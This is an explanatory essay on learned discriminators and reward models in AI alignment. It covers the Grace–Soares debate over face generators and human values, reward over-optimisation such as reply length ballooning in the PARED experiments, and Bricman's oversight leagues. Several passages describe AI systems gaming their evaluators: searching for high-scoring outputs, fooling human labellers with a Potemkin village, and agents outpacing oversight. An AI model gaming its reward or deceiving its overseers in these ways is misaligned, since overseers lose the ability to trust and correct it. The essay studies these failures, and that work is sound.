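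The reason is much the same as with the blank letter. Hair can fall in countless ways, so each arrangement gets a much smaller share of the probability than a smooth patch, which has few variants. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) found a similar mismatch in DenseFlow, a model that computes exact probabilities. DenseFlow gave deliberately unusual pictures a higher probability than highly photorealistic ones, and it also gave sketches a high probability.

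### The picture with the highest score

An ideal discriminator's score follows the density ratio $p/q$, so its highest-scoring face is the kind the generator most under-produces relative to the photographs. If the generator matched the photographs exactly, all faces would score the same. For a picture that neither source ever produces, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Training doesn't include such pictures, so a real network can give them any score, and a search over every possible picture will find the ones it happens to score highest.

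DeepDream, which Google engineers released in 2015, shows the kind of picture such a search can find. The program starts from a photograph or random noise and changes the pixels step by step to strengthen the response of a chosen part of an image classifier. Its pictures became famous for the eyes and dog faces that appear in clouds and trees. DeepDream uses a network trained to recognise objects, but the procedure would be the same for a network trained to separate real faces from generated ones.

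### Smiles and faces

The difference between sampling and maximising is central to a dispute about whether machines can learn human values from examples. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more capable machines as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, answered that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by pictures of smiles.

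Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He argued that no training data can fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". A machine trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people learns to separate those photographs, but they don't determine how it should classify a smile-shaped molecule, since none of them shows one.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, drew the opposite lesson from image generators. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, considers the claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin the result. Her reply runs roughly like this:

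1. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face.
2. Models that learn from photographs do not leave out the nose, or anything else that important.
3. Human values may be learnable in the same way.
4. A system trained on enough examples could therefore learn them without a disastrous omission.

The argument applies to a machine's behavior only if we also assume that a system that has learned people's values will act on them.

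Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but said the most face-like thing they could produce would not look much like a human face. Other people made the comparison with DeepDream in the comments on Grace's post; Soares did not call the image monstrous or say how one would find it.

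### Replies to Soares

One commenter read Soares as asking for the most probable point in a generator's space of random inputs. For a GAN, that point is the all-zero input, and the commenter showed that a version of StyleGAN, Nvidia's face generator, turns it into a normal face.

That test doesn't settle much, because the most probable input need not produce the most probable picture. A generator spreads some regions of its input over a wide range of pictures and compresses others into a narrow range, which changes the probability density. In one dimension, if $z$ follows a standard bell curve and $x = e^z$, the most probable $z$ is 0, which gives $x = 1$, but the probability density of $x$ peaks at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The result for StyleGAN is therefore compatible with the cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found, and it doesn't show which picture a discriminator would score highest.

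The same commenter guessed that Soares might have meant the face the discriminator scores highest, and asked why that should matter when nobody generates faces that way. Another defender of Grace's analogy added that a diffusion model does not search for the most face-like picture, and that giving it more computing power makes its faces more realistic, not more extreme.

A critic of the analogy accepted all of this and said it was the problem. A machine that writes typical essays isn't much help to someone who wants a very good one. They need a measure of quality that still works when a machine searches hard for essays that score well on it. A function that samples faces doesn't have to work under such a search, so success at sampling faces is weak evidence that anyone can learn a score that would.

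Grace's defender proposed dropping the search. Instead of looking for the plan with the highest score, a machine could sample from the plans that are likely to turn out well:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; P(\text{plan})\,P(\text{good} \mid \text{plan})$$

The first factor comes from a generative model of plausible plans, and the second from a discriminator that estimates whether a plan leads to a good result. Their product is the reweighted distribution with $\log P(\text{good} \mid \text{plan})$ as the score and $\beta = 1$. A page of apologies would score well on the second factor but have almost no probability under the first.

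Another commenter thought Soares had missed Grace's claim, and read her as saying only that learned models don't leave out key features. The quality of generated faces supports that claim, whether or not a search for the images a discriminator scores highest would also find realistic faces. This seems the fairest reading of her analogy, but it makes the analogy less reassuring, because a machine that pursues goals by searching for high scores would need more than a model that includes the key features.

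### Training against a frozen discriminator

People sometimes reach for pictures to settle the matter, and some striking ones exist. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2020), in *Amplifying The Uncanny*, took a StyleGAN that already produced realistic faces, froze its discriminator and continued to train the generator. But they reversed the usual aim and trained the generator to make pictures the discriminator would class as fake. Broad (2026), in *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium*, gives the objective as

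$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,1 - \log D_f(G(z))\,\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the frozen discriminator. The expression grows as $D_f$ falls, so training heads towards a score of zero. It also has no upper limit, which means there is no best picture at which training could stop.

After 500 updates, the faces had a heavy red tint with blue around the eyes, which were often misaligned, and the hair had a mechanically regular texture. Broad and colleagues think these features exaggerate the generator's ordinary flaws. By 2,000 updates, nearly every input produced the same picture, a caricature with barely recognisable features. The outcome also depended on when they froze the networks. An earlier, lower-resolution version drifted towards muddy, washed-out faces, and a later one towards hard, rectangular noses and mouths.

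These faces look like what Soares described, but they are the pictures a discriminator scores as least real, and this experiment can't show what it would score as most real. A discriminator could be right about which faces look fake whether it gives its highest score to something strange or to an ordinary photograph.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, after reinforcement learning had raised its PickScore, a fixed score computed by a network trained on people's choices between pictures. Human evaluators found the new pictures more attractive than the original model's but lower in image quality. When the reward was for legible text instead, the text improved but the pictures became less attractive. Existing reward models also gave low scores to many high-quality pictures, so the highest-scoring pictures were evidently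 not the best ones.

To fix this, they compared the average score of the generated pictures with that of a set of reference pictures. When the generated pictures scored higher, which must be wrong if the references are better, they retrained the scoring network with the references as positives and the generated pictures as negatives. Human evaluators preferred the resulting generator to the one trained on the fixed PickScore 70% of the time. The references came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so part of what the evaluators liked may have been that model's style.

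This supports a mild version of Soares's objection. Raising a fixed score made pictures worse in some respects, and in Chi and colleagues' text experiments it made replies grow to four times the proper length. But the images in the PickScore experiment were still recognisable as pictures. Reinforcement learning adjusted a generator that already made good images, which is a much more limited search than one over every possible arrangement of pixels.

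Image researchers now often avoid the problem by never freezing the discriminator. *AdvDMD* (2026) keeps retraining one on reference and generated pictures, and uses it to score noisy, half-finished pictures as well as final ones. Grace's defender recommended the same for planning machines and called a fixed discriminator a straw man. Retraining works, but someone has to notice bad outputs and supply better examples. This is easy with pictures. It is harder with plans, because someone may have to carry out a plan before anyone can tell that the discriminator was wrong, and there are no approved examples for situations that have never arisen.

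### Do values resemble faces?

The success of image models is evidence against part of what people believed in 2008. Yudkowsky's chess example of wishful thinking about learning was to train a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves and expect it to produce winning ones. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned in a broadly similar way from games against itself. Another replied that these programs also search ahead through possible moves, so their play doesn't come from the network alone. Even so, networks have learned many categories that nobody could define, and earlier than most people expected.

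Faces are an unusually favourable case because anyone can see at a glance whether a generated face has a nose. Judging whether an outcome is good can take years, and an outcome can look good without being good. The critic of the analogy imagined replacing the learned discriminator with many perfect human labellers. A machine that searched hard for outcomes they would approve could still find a Potemkin village, a display built to impress inspectors. The labellers could prevent this only if deceiving them were at least as hard as doing the task.

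Occasional mistakes by a face generator also do little harm. If one picture in a thousand has three eyes, the user can discard it. The shop could discard bad letters in the same way if somebody read them before sending them, but some actions can't be reviewed before they take effect.

Face models may also have learned faces incompletely. An examination of StyleGAN's discriminator found that it gave systematically lower realness scores to men with long hair than to men with short hair, and lower scores to faces of certain races. The generator trained with it still made convincing portraits. Unlike missing noses, which would be obvious in a handful of samples, a tendency to under-score some people can be detected only by comparing groups.

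Grace's defender offered another reason for optimism. Judging plans may prove easier than making them, since networks that recognise objects better than people do existed years before networks that could generate realistic pictures. This is plausible for ordinary plans, and it fits the gap between checking and producing in logic formulas. But accuracy on photographs did not protect such classifiers from pictures chosen to activate them strongly, which is how DeepDream made its dog faces.

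### Staying typical and getting better

Sampling from good outcomes protects against the page of apologies because the model of plausible plans rules it out. The critic objected that this protection sacrifices quality for typicality. Faces are already typical of the pictures in the training data, so a face generator loses little. For contrast, the critic suggested training a diffusion model on pictures without faces and then using a face classifier to steer it towards faces. Nobody in the exchange tried this, but the critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get this way and that the results would be weird and nightmarish.

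A small calculation shows when the objection matters. Let $g$ be the share of plausible plans that are truly good, and $f$ the share that are bad but fool the discriminator. If the discriminator accepts both kinds and rejects everything else, the share of bad plans among the accepted ones is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

Suppose the discriminator wrongly accepts one plausible plan in a million. If the task is easy and one plan in a thousand is good, only about 0.1% of the accepted plans are bad. If the task is hard and only one plan in a billion is good, 99.9% of them are bad. Most accepted plans are bad when good plans are rarer than the discriminator's mistakes, even though no step in this procedure maximises anything.

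The bad plans that get through would also look realistic. Grace's defender used pictures to argue that the failure to worry about is a lifelike picture of a corpse from a model asked for a happy person, rather than a grotesque face. A strong generator paired with a weak discriminator produces errors of this kind, which are harder to spot than DeepDream's.

A related proposal, quantilisation, makes the trade-off explicit. The machine ranks the plans a person might try by score and samples from the top fraction $t$. It is at most $1/t$ times as likely as a person to choose any given plan, so with $t = 0.01$, a disaster that people would cause once in a million attempts happens at most once in ten thousand. The same limit applies to brilliant plans that people almost never think of. A different commenter warned that some plans people might well try are themselves dangerous, such as building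 a machine that maximises a score without restraint.

A sampler therefore gives up more quality when the wanted outputs are further from ordinary ones. The supervisor's favourite reply, the refund with a replacement teapot, is already in the clerks' files, so modest reweighting can make it common. The critic expected good outcomes for goals that no person has achieved to look strange by present standards, so a model that stays close to precedent would miss them. Grace's defender answered that a planning model can retrain on the results of its own simulated plans, which would gradually make new kinds of plan typical. This would widen the range of plans, but also take the discriminator further from the examples people had judged.

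### Modelling a preference and acting on it

Several commenters thought the discussion of learning was beside the point. In their view, the old worry was that a capable machine would understand human values and pursue something else, not that it would fail to understand them. Soares had hinted at this too when he listed, among his other objections, whether anyone can aim a machine at a human concept.

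Others replied that the 2008 essay doesn't fully fit that account, since Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication" in it. It matters how early the learning happens, because a machine that understands values only after it has become too powerful to correct is no help to anyone trying to set its goals. Image generators are some evidence for Grace's view on this narrower question, because they learned an intricate concept from examples while they still couldn't do most other things.

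A face generator only produces samples from the distribution it has learned, so there is almost no difference between what it has learned and how it behaves. The same is true of a language model after supervised fine-tuning on the clerks' letters.

Reinforcement learning on a separate score can train a model to produce outputs that the model itself could predict people would dislike. For example, the shop's model might be able to predict, when asked, that the supervisor would hate a page of apologies. If the discriminator rewards apologies, training will make them more common anyway, because the update depends on the score and does not use the model's prediction. The shop could try using that prediction as the score instead. Training would then push the model to write whatever letter its own estimate of the supervisor's preferences rates most highly, and that estimate would have to be accurate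 for letters she has never seen.

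## What outputs and scores show about the learned preference

"Learned preference" can refer to a score function, which gives a number to any letter, to the features it depends on, such as length or apologies, or to the distribution of letters a model writes. Two systems can match in one of these senses and differ in another. Two discriminators may give every letter in the shop's files the same score, although one responds to apologies and the other to the word "sorry". Only a letter that apologises without that word would get different scores from them. Similarly, two score functions that differ only on letters in verse would train the same model if the model never writes verse.

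### Letters the model never writes

Sampling measures the distribution directly, as when Damani and colleagues counted how many generated stories had an ominous tone. If a thousand of the shop's generated replies contain no voucher, the shop can be 95% confident that the model offers vouchers in fewer than 0.3% of replies.

The score is harder to infer, because frequencies also depend on the starting model. Suppose training with a KL penalty has reached its exact optimum, so that the trained model $q$ is proportional to $q_0 e^{r/\beta}$, where $q_0$ is the starting model. Then

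$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{q(y_1)}{q_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{q(y_2)}{q_0(y_2)}\right]$$

Suppose training raises replacement offers from 10% to 30% of replies and lowers plain refunds from 60% to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a replacement offer then scores 0.15 higher than a plain refund. Someone who saw only the trained model's replies would guess that refunds score higher, because they are still more common.

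The formula gives no value for a reply that appears in neither set of samples, but the model may still score such a reply above a worse one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes through a network of points. In each pair, only one route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. They used the model's change in log-probability as the score. On new networks, the model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time but never generated a correct route.

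They also proved that, in general, a score can put every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in $10^{12}$ attempts, the trained model may still need about 45 million attempts to write one.

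### The score inside a language model

The score in that experiment was an implicit reward, $\beta \log (p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, the same log ratio that DPO and SPIN train. An explicit reward model instead passes the network's internal representation of the whole reply through a final layer that outputs one number. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models on the same pairs.

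In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen replies expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, with four wordings of each. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had moved the implicit reward for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

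Replies of a single token show why the implicit reward depends so much on wording. Let $h$ be the network's representation of the prompt, which stays fixed here, and let $u_y$ be the vector it stores for token $y$. The probabilities share a normalising constant, which cancels in the comparison:

$$\log p_\theta(y^+) - \log p_\theta(y^-) = (u_{y^+} - u_{y^-}) \cdot h$$

A training step changes only the vectors of the two tokens in the pair. Any two tokens that never appeared in training keep their relative scores, whatever they mean. An explicit reward can generalize better to such tokens, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. In longer replies, words that could fill the same place also share a fixed total probability, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely.

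The team then tested six models with one to eight billion parameters, trained on ordinary chat comparisons. Implicit rewards were usually less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated replies. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, so their disadvantage comes more from new wording than from new subjects.

These experiments used preference pairs, but SPIN's score has the same form. If the shop trained its model with SPIN and then ranked new letters by the log ratio, "we will refund you" might score well and "your money is on its way back" might score badly, even if the supervisor saw no difference. The model could still write good letters in the wording it had learned.

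### A discriminator small enough to read

An explicit reward model usually has millions of weights or more, and nobody can tell what it responds to by looking at them. Wiliński and colleagues designed PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), released in July 2026, to have a discriminator that people can read. Its feature map $\phi$ reduces each reply to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model, Gemma 3 27B
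- the shares of five topics, which a program derives from words that tend to occur together
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression,

$$D(y) = \sigma\big(w \cdot P_2(\phi(y)) + b\big)$$

where $P_2$ lists the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products. The weights $w$ therefore show how each feature, alone or with another, affects the score. The reward is $\log D$.

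GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and safety, once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own discriminator. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the discriminator separates demonstrations from a model's samples. It is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random sample, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

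These discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's well, with an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. But the answers they picked as the best of sixteen won only 58.2% of untied comparisons. The win rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult figure is within the margin of error of no benefit.

One of the team's control tests suggests another reason for the gap besides the lack of variety among the sixteen replies. When the team compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with GPT-5.1's answers to neutral instructions, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for both audiences together in the main test. Much of the separation in the main test may therefore have come from differences between the models that wrote the replies.

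### Training on PARED's score

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and refitted the discriminator as the model changed. A Gemini model compared the trained model's replies with the original model's. It judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, excluding ties, for Qwen and a second model, Gemma 3-4B. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

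| Method | Qwen, from original | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, from original | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 79.0 | – | 50.1 |
| DPO, demonstrations against samples | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

PARED improved both models after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, so the discriminator extracted something from them that fine-tuning had missed. It is less clear whether the discriminator's weights are better than a plain average. They beat the average by 12 points with the fine-tuned Qwen but fell 14 points short of it with the fine-tuned Gemma.

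With only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached 64.6% when applied to the original Qwen and 65.5% when applied after fine-tuning, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, it reached 71.7% on the original Qwen and 66.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

A model can achieve a high win rate even when training moves its replies further from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the replies and the demonstrations using eight features. When training began from the original Qwen, this distance fell by 69%. When it began from the fine-tuned Qwen, the distance roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, yet this run had the best win rate in the table. The judge must have favored something other than a closer match on these features. The researchers acknowledge that part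 of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

### The length study

To find out what refitting contributes, the team also trained the fine-tuned Qwen against a discriminator frozen at the start. The discriminator's weights on length were a warning sign before training began. The adult discriminator had weights of +2.57 on length and +2.75 on length squared, and the children's discriminator had weights of +3.75 and +0.88.

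Such weights are hard to interpret on their own because length also appears in products with other features. For adults, the product of length and helpfulness had a weight of −1.78, and the product of length and harmlessness had a weight of +2.68. If a reply scores 9 out of 10 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and we ignore topics, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that the discriminator assigns to "demonstration" by about 15 for adults and about 7 for children.

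The average length of the model's replies rose from 574 tokens at the start of training to 1,480 at the end, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC on held-out replies fell to 0.076.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking has reversed. A random demonstration outscored a random reply from the model only 7.6% of the time. The discriminator still separated the two groups sharply, so reversing its scores would have produced a good classifier. As a reward, however, it now scored the model's overlong replies as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own replies.

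However, judged quality fell. The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of its comparisons before this training and 58.1% after it. With a refitted discriminator, average length ended near 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate rose to 85.8%. In a direct comparison, the model trained with refitting beat the model trained without it 84.2% of the time.

Leaving length out of the feature map worked almost as well. With the other seven features, the fine-tuned model reached 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. Freezing also did less damage when training began from the original Qwen, where replies didn't grow out of control. The starting point may matter because the discriminator could barely distinguish the fine-tuned model's replies from the demonstrations, with an AUC of only 0.52 at the start of the run with refitting. A discriminator frozen at that point keeps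 rewarding slight or accidental differences throughout training.

An AUC near 0.5 is also weak evidence that two distributions match. PARED's best discriminator gives every reply a score of one half exactly when the averages of the features, their squares and their products are the same for both distributions. Suppose half the clerks' letters have 200 words and half have 400, while the lengths of the model's letters follow a bell curve with the same average and spread. A discriminator that uses only length and its square can't tell the two sets apart, even though the clerks never write a 300-word letter and the model's letters are usually close to that length.

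### When a score stops tracking quality

The length study is a clear case of over-optimisation, and a short calculation shows when it sets in. Let $r$ be the learned score and $u$ the quality people care about. Suppose training moves the model along the family $q_\lambda \propto q_0 e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures how hard it pursues the score. Differentiating the average quality gives

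$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q_\lambda}(u, r)$$

Quality therefore rises as long as better replies tend to score higher among the replies the model currently writes, and falls once that relationship reverses. If the shop's letters run from 100 to 300 words and the longer ones are better, rewarding length improves the letters at first. Once most letters have 1,000 words, the shorter ones are better, and the same reward makes the letters worse.

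Accuracy on the original letters can't reveal this, because the covariance has to be measured on current letters. A KL penalty limits $\lambda$, but in PARED's experiments the penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) was too weak to prevent the growth in length. Refitting changes $r$ itself, but only through the features available to the discriminator.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. When they let it move further from the starting model, its text earned a higher reward but became less natural.

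### What raters taught early summarisation models

The same team also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices among four summaries for each task. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source better than the models' summaries.

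Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters preferred copied summaries. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. When the researchers checked thirty summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from supervised fine-tuning. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why raters preferred copies to human summaries, so the researchers concluded that some raters probably checked for copying because it was quick.

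The summaries can't show whether the reward model had learned to score copying or accuracy, since copied sentences are nearly always accurate. Comparing its scores for an accurate paraphrase and a misleading excerpt would have helped distinguish the two. The trained model's apparent good judgement in skipping greetings and other preambles did not come from the reward, because GPT-2 already skipped them before this training.

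The model's starting point also affected how much it copied. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on human summaries before training it on raters' choices, the model copied only 6% of its sentences for Reddit and 30% for news. The outputs from the two starting points would suggest quite different preferences, although the raters had the same instructions.

### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

A reward model can also be examined without using it to train another model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model.

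A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another reward model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest. Its lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code, but they also included "homosexuals".

The team then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where about 12,500 people had ranked things, people and concepts in pairs. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the public did, and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%, where chance would give 50%. Of roughly 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked near 200th with the public and near 6,600th in the models' average. The likely cause is that examples of unsafe text often mention such groups, so a reward model trained to penalise that text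 also learns to penalise the words for them. This is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the team controlled for how positive the words were, though not in every model or for every form of the question. This suggests that some of the score comes from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and finds the same differences in the log-probabilities of the underlying models. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the preference data, so a score can contain preferences that nobody expressed during feedback.

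There are too many possible longer answers to try each one, so Christian and colleagues began with a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them to raise the score. This is a text version of the search in the argument about faces. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many others were just as ungrammatical, but the results were still recognisably about love and happiness.

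Single words are an unusual test for a model trained on whole replies. A strange score for a code fragment may never affect a chatbot that wouldn't give that fragment as an answer. The penalty on names of groups is more worrying because ordinary replies contain those names, but the experiment didn't measure how training on these scores affects a chatbot.

### Reading the feedback itself

Researchers can also infer preferences from the data before training a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both replies in every pair are equally formal, the data can't show whether raters prefer formal replies.

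Their method has three steps:

1. A program turns the replies in each pair into vectors and subtracts one from the other. A small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features.
2. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it predicts where the feature appears in other pairs.
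3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

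Preferences often differed between datasets. On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. The team reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other abilities did not decline.

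These effects are correlations. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower, even though three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data might still penalise mentions of sustainability where it is relevant.

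The shop's files have the same limit, since they show only how the clerks and the model differ. If the clerks and the model differ in both signature and kindness, and those traits always appear together, the files can't show which one the supervisor cares about.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use background knowledge to narrow down such explanations. They point out that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names early in the alphabet, though the choice fits both explanations. In their method, a language model lists plausible reasons for choices in a domain. The method then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and finds the direction for each in a text model's vector space. After each choice, people see what the system has inferred about them and can correct it.

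The team tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The preference model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to random ones, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. The named dimensions captured only about 14–17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot replies, so they leave out a good deal that might matter. But they would let the supervisor remove "signs with a first name" from the list of things she wants, which she could not do by collecting more letters from the same clerks.

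## Whether training against generated outputs leads to human preferences

On a more hopeful view, nobody needs to correct the discriminator by hand, because enough training against a good generator will do it. The argument has four premises:

1. The approved outputs fix the target, because they reflect what people want.
2. As the generator improves, its outputs become negatives that differ from the approved ones in ever subtler ways.
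3. The discriminator learns to exclude each new kind of negative.
4. An output that the discriminator can no longer exclude is one that people want.

In the shop, the first negatives might be rude or off topic. Once the model wrote politely, its letters might still quote the wrong price, and the discriminator would learn to check prices. After enough rounds, the discriminator should accept only letters the supervisor would be glad to send.

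### Oversight leagues

In 2022 Paul Bricman published the fullest version of this argument, a training scheme he called oversight leagues. In his terms, the generator is an agent, since it may act as well as write, and the discriminator is an evaluator. He lists five assumptions:

- "AGI Hard, Human Values Harder": before very powerful AI arrives, people are unlikely to find an exact formula for human values, so they will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
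- "Linear Capability Ordering": a sufficiently capable agent can game any fixed evaluator, and a single scale shows which of the two is ahead.
- "Humans Are Not True Gamers": human overseers can't improve fast enough to keep up with the agent.
- "Zone of Proximal Development": the agent can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but not from one that is far ahead.
- "Point of No Return": an agent that gets even a little ahead can make its lead permanent.

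If all this is true, the evaluator has to improve automatically and at least as fast as the agent. Each therefore trains against the latest version of the other and a mixture of older versions, so that neither forgets earlier strategies. Bricman took this method from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

The evaluator gets extra training to keep it ahead of the agent. It is trained against simulated future versions of the agent, which steers it away from updates the agent could easily counter. It is also trained on examples with tiny changes chosen to cause the largest possible error.

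The last addition is contrastive dreaming. A program searches for an input with the highest possible score, much as DeepDream does, and can make large changes to the input. The result is then added to the negatives. If the shop's evaluator rewarded apologies, the first result might be the page of apologies, and training on that page would teach the evaluator not to always score more apologies higher.

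Bricman argues that the agent and the evaluator can't both gain by colluding, since the evaluator's training rewards it for judging human-likeness accurately, and inflating the agent's scores would make it less accurate. He has no such answer for an agent that can already simulate and game its evaluator. He calls that case "game over", and the scheme is meant to prevent it.

AlphaStar could rely on the rules of StarCraft to determine who won each game, however strange the play. The shop lacks this advantage because an oversight league has no comparable rules for human values. It has only a file of approved examples and a record of which outputs the agent produced.

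### Several evaluators can fit the same examples

In *All of Paul Bricman's Comments + Replies*, Bricman sums up the case against his scheme with a comment from "Adam", probably the researcher Adam Shimi, whom he thanks in the proposal. Adam pointed out that the process could have many limits consistent with the initial examples, and he saw no argument that it would reach one that people want.

Bricman's argument on the other side was that the agent supplies an unlimited number of negatives. But these negatives contain no new information about people. Let $V$ be the supervisor's preference, $S$ the approved file and $E$ the final evaluator. The program computes every generated output and every dream from $S$, the starting networks and some random numbers. If the starting networks are fixed, her preference can affect the evaluator only through the file, so

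$$I(V;E) \le I(V;S)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two supervisors would approve the same file, but one would refund a customer who complains every month and the other wouldn't. The league treats them identically, however long it runs.

Extra rounds can still help a network use information already in the file. Bricman wondered how adversarial training compares with training on positive examples alone. Zheng and colleagues' image models offer a partial answer. After further training by the original method had stopped helping, generated negatives brought the models closer to the photographs. A pretrained network also starts out knowing much about customers and complaints, which may lead it to the right preference among the many that fit. That is a reason to expect good results from a particular starting network rather than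 from the league.

Two recent experiments are relevant to the premise that approved outputs determine what a model learns. Training with VARL's discriminator alone didn't lead a model to fix bugs correctly, but training with RARO's critic did lead a model to correct answers on number puzzles. So the result depends on what the discriminator can infer, as well as on the approved examples.

### What is easy to measure

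Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what connects the property the evaluator selects for with what people want. He worried that the scheme would produce a capable agent devoted to some "legible" goal, meaning one that is easy to measure, such as whatever makes a person press the Like button. People's preferences often aren't legible. A machine has to infer them as hidden parts of a model of the person, and Steiner added that only some models are suitable.

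Bricman wasn't sure that pressure from the agent would be enough for the evaluator to learn human preferences fully. He conceded that the evaluator never interacts with people, and considered letting it ask them for more positive examples. He saw GANs as evidence on both sides. Their training objective is easy to measure, yet they get close to distributions that nobody can describe, such as that of photographs of faces. However, their pictures still contain artefacts.

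GAN theory suggests that successful training also leaves the discriminator unable to rank outputs. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator scores every output one half. The generator then holds what training has learned, but it only copies the approved distribution well and doesn't model what the supervisor likes best.

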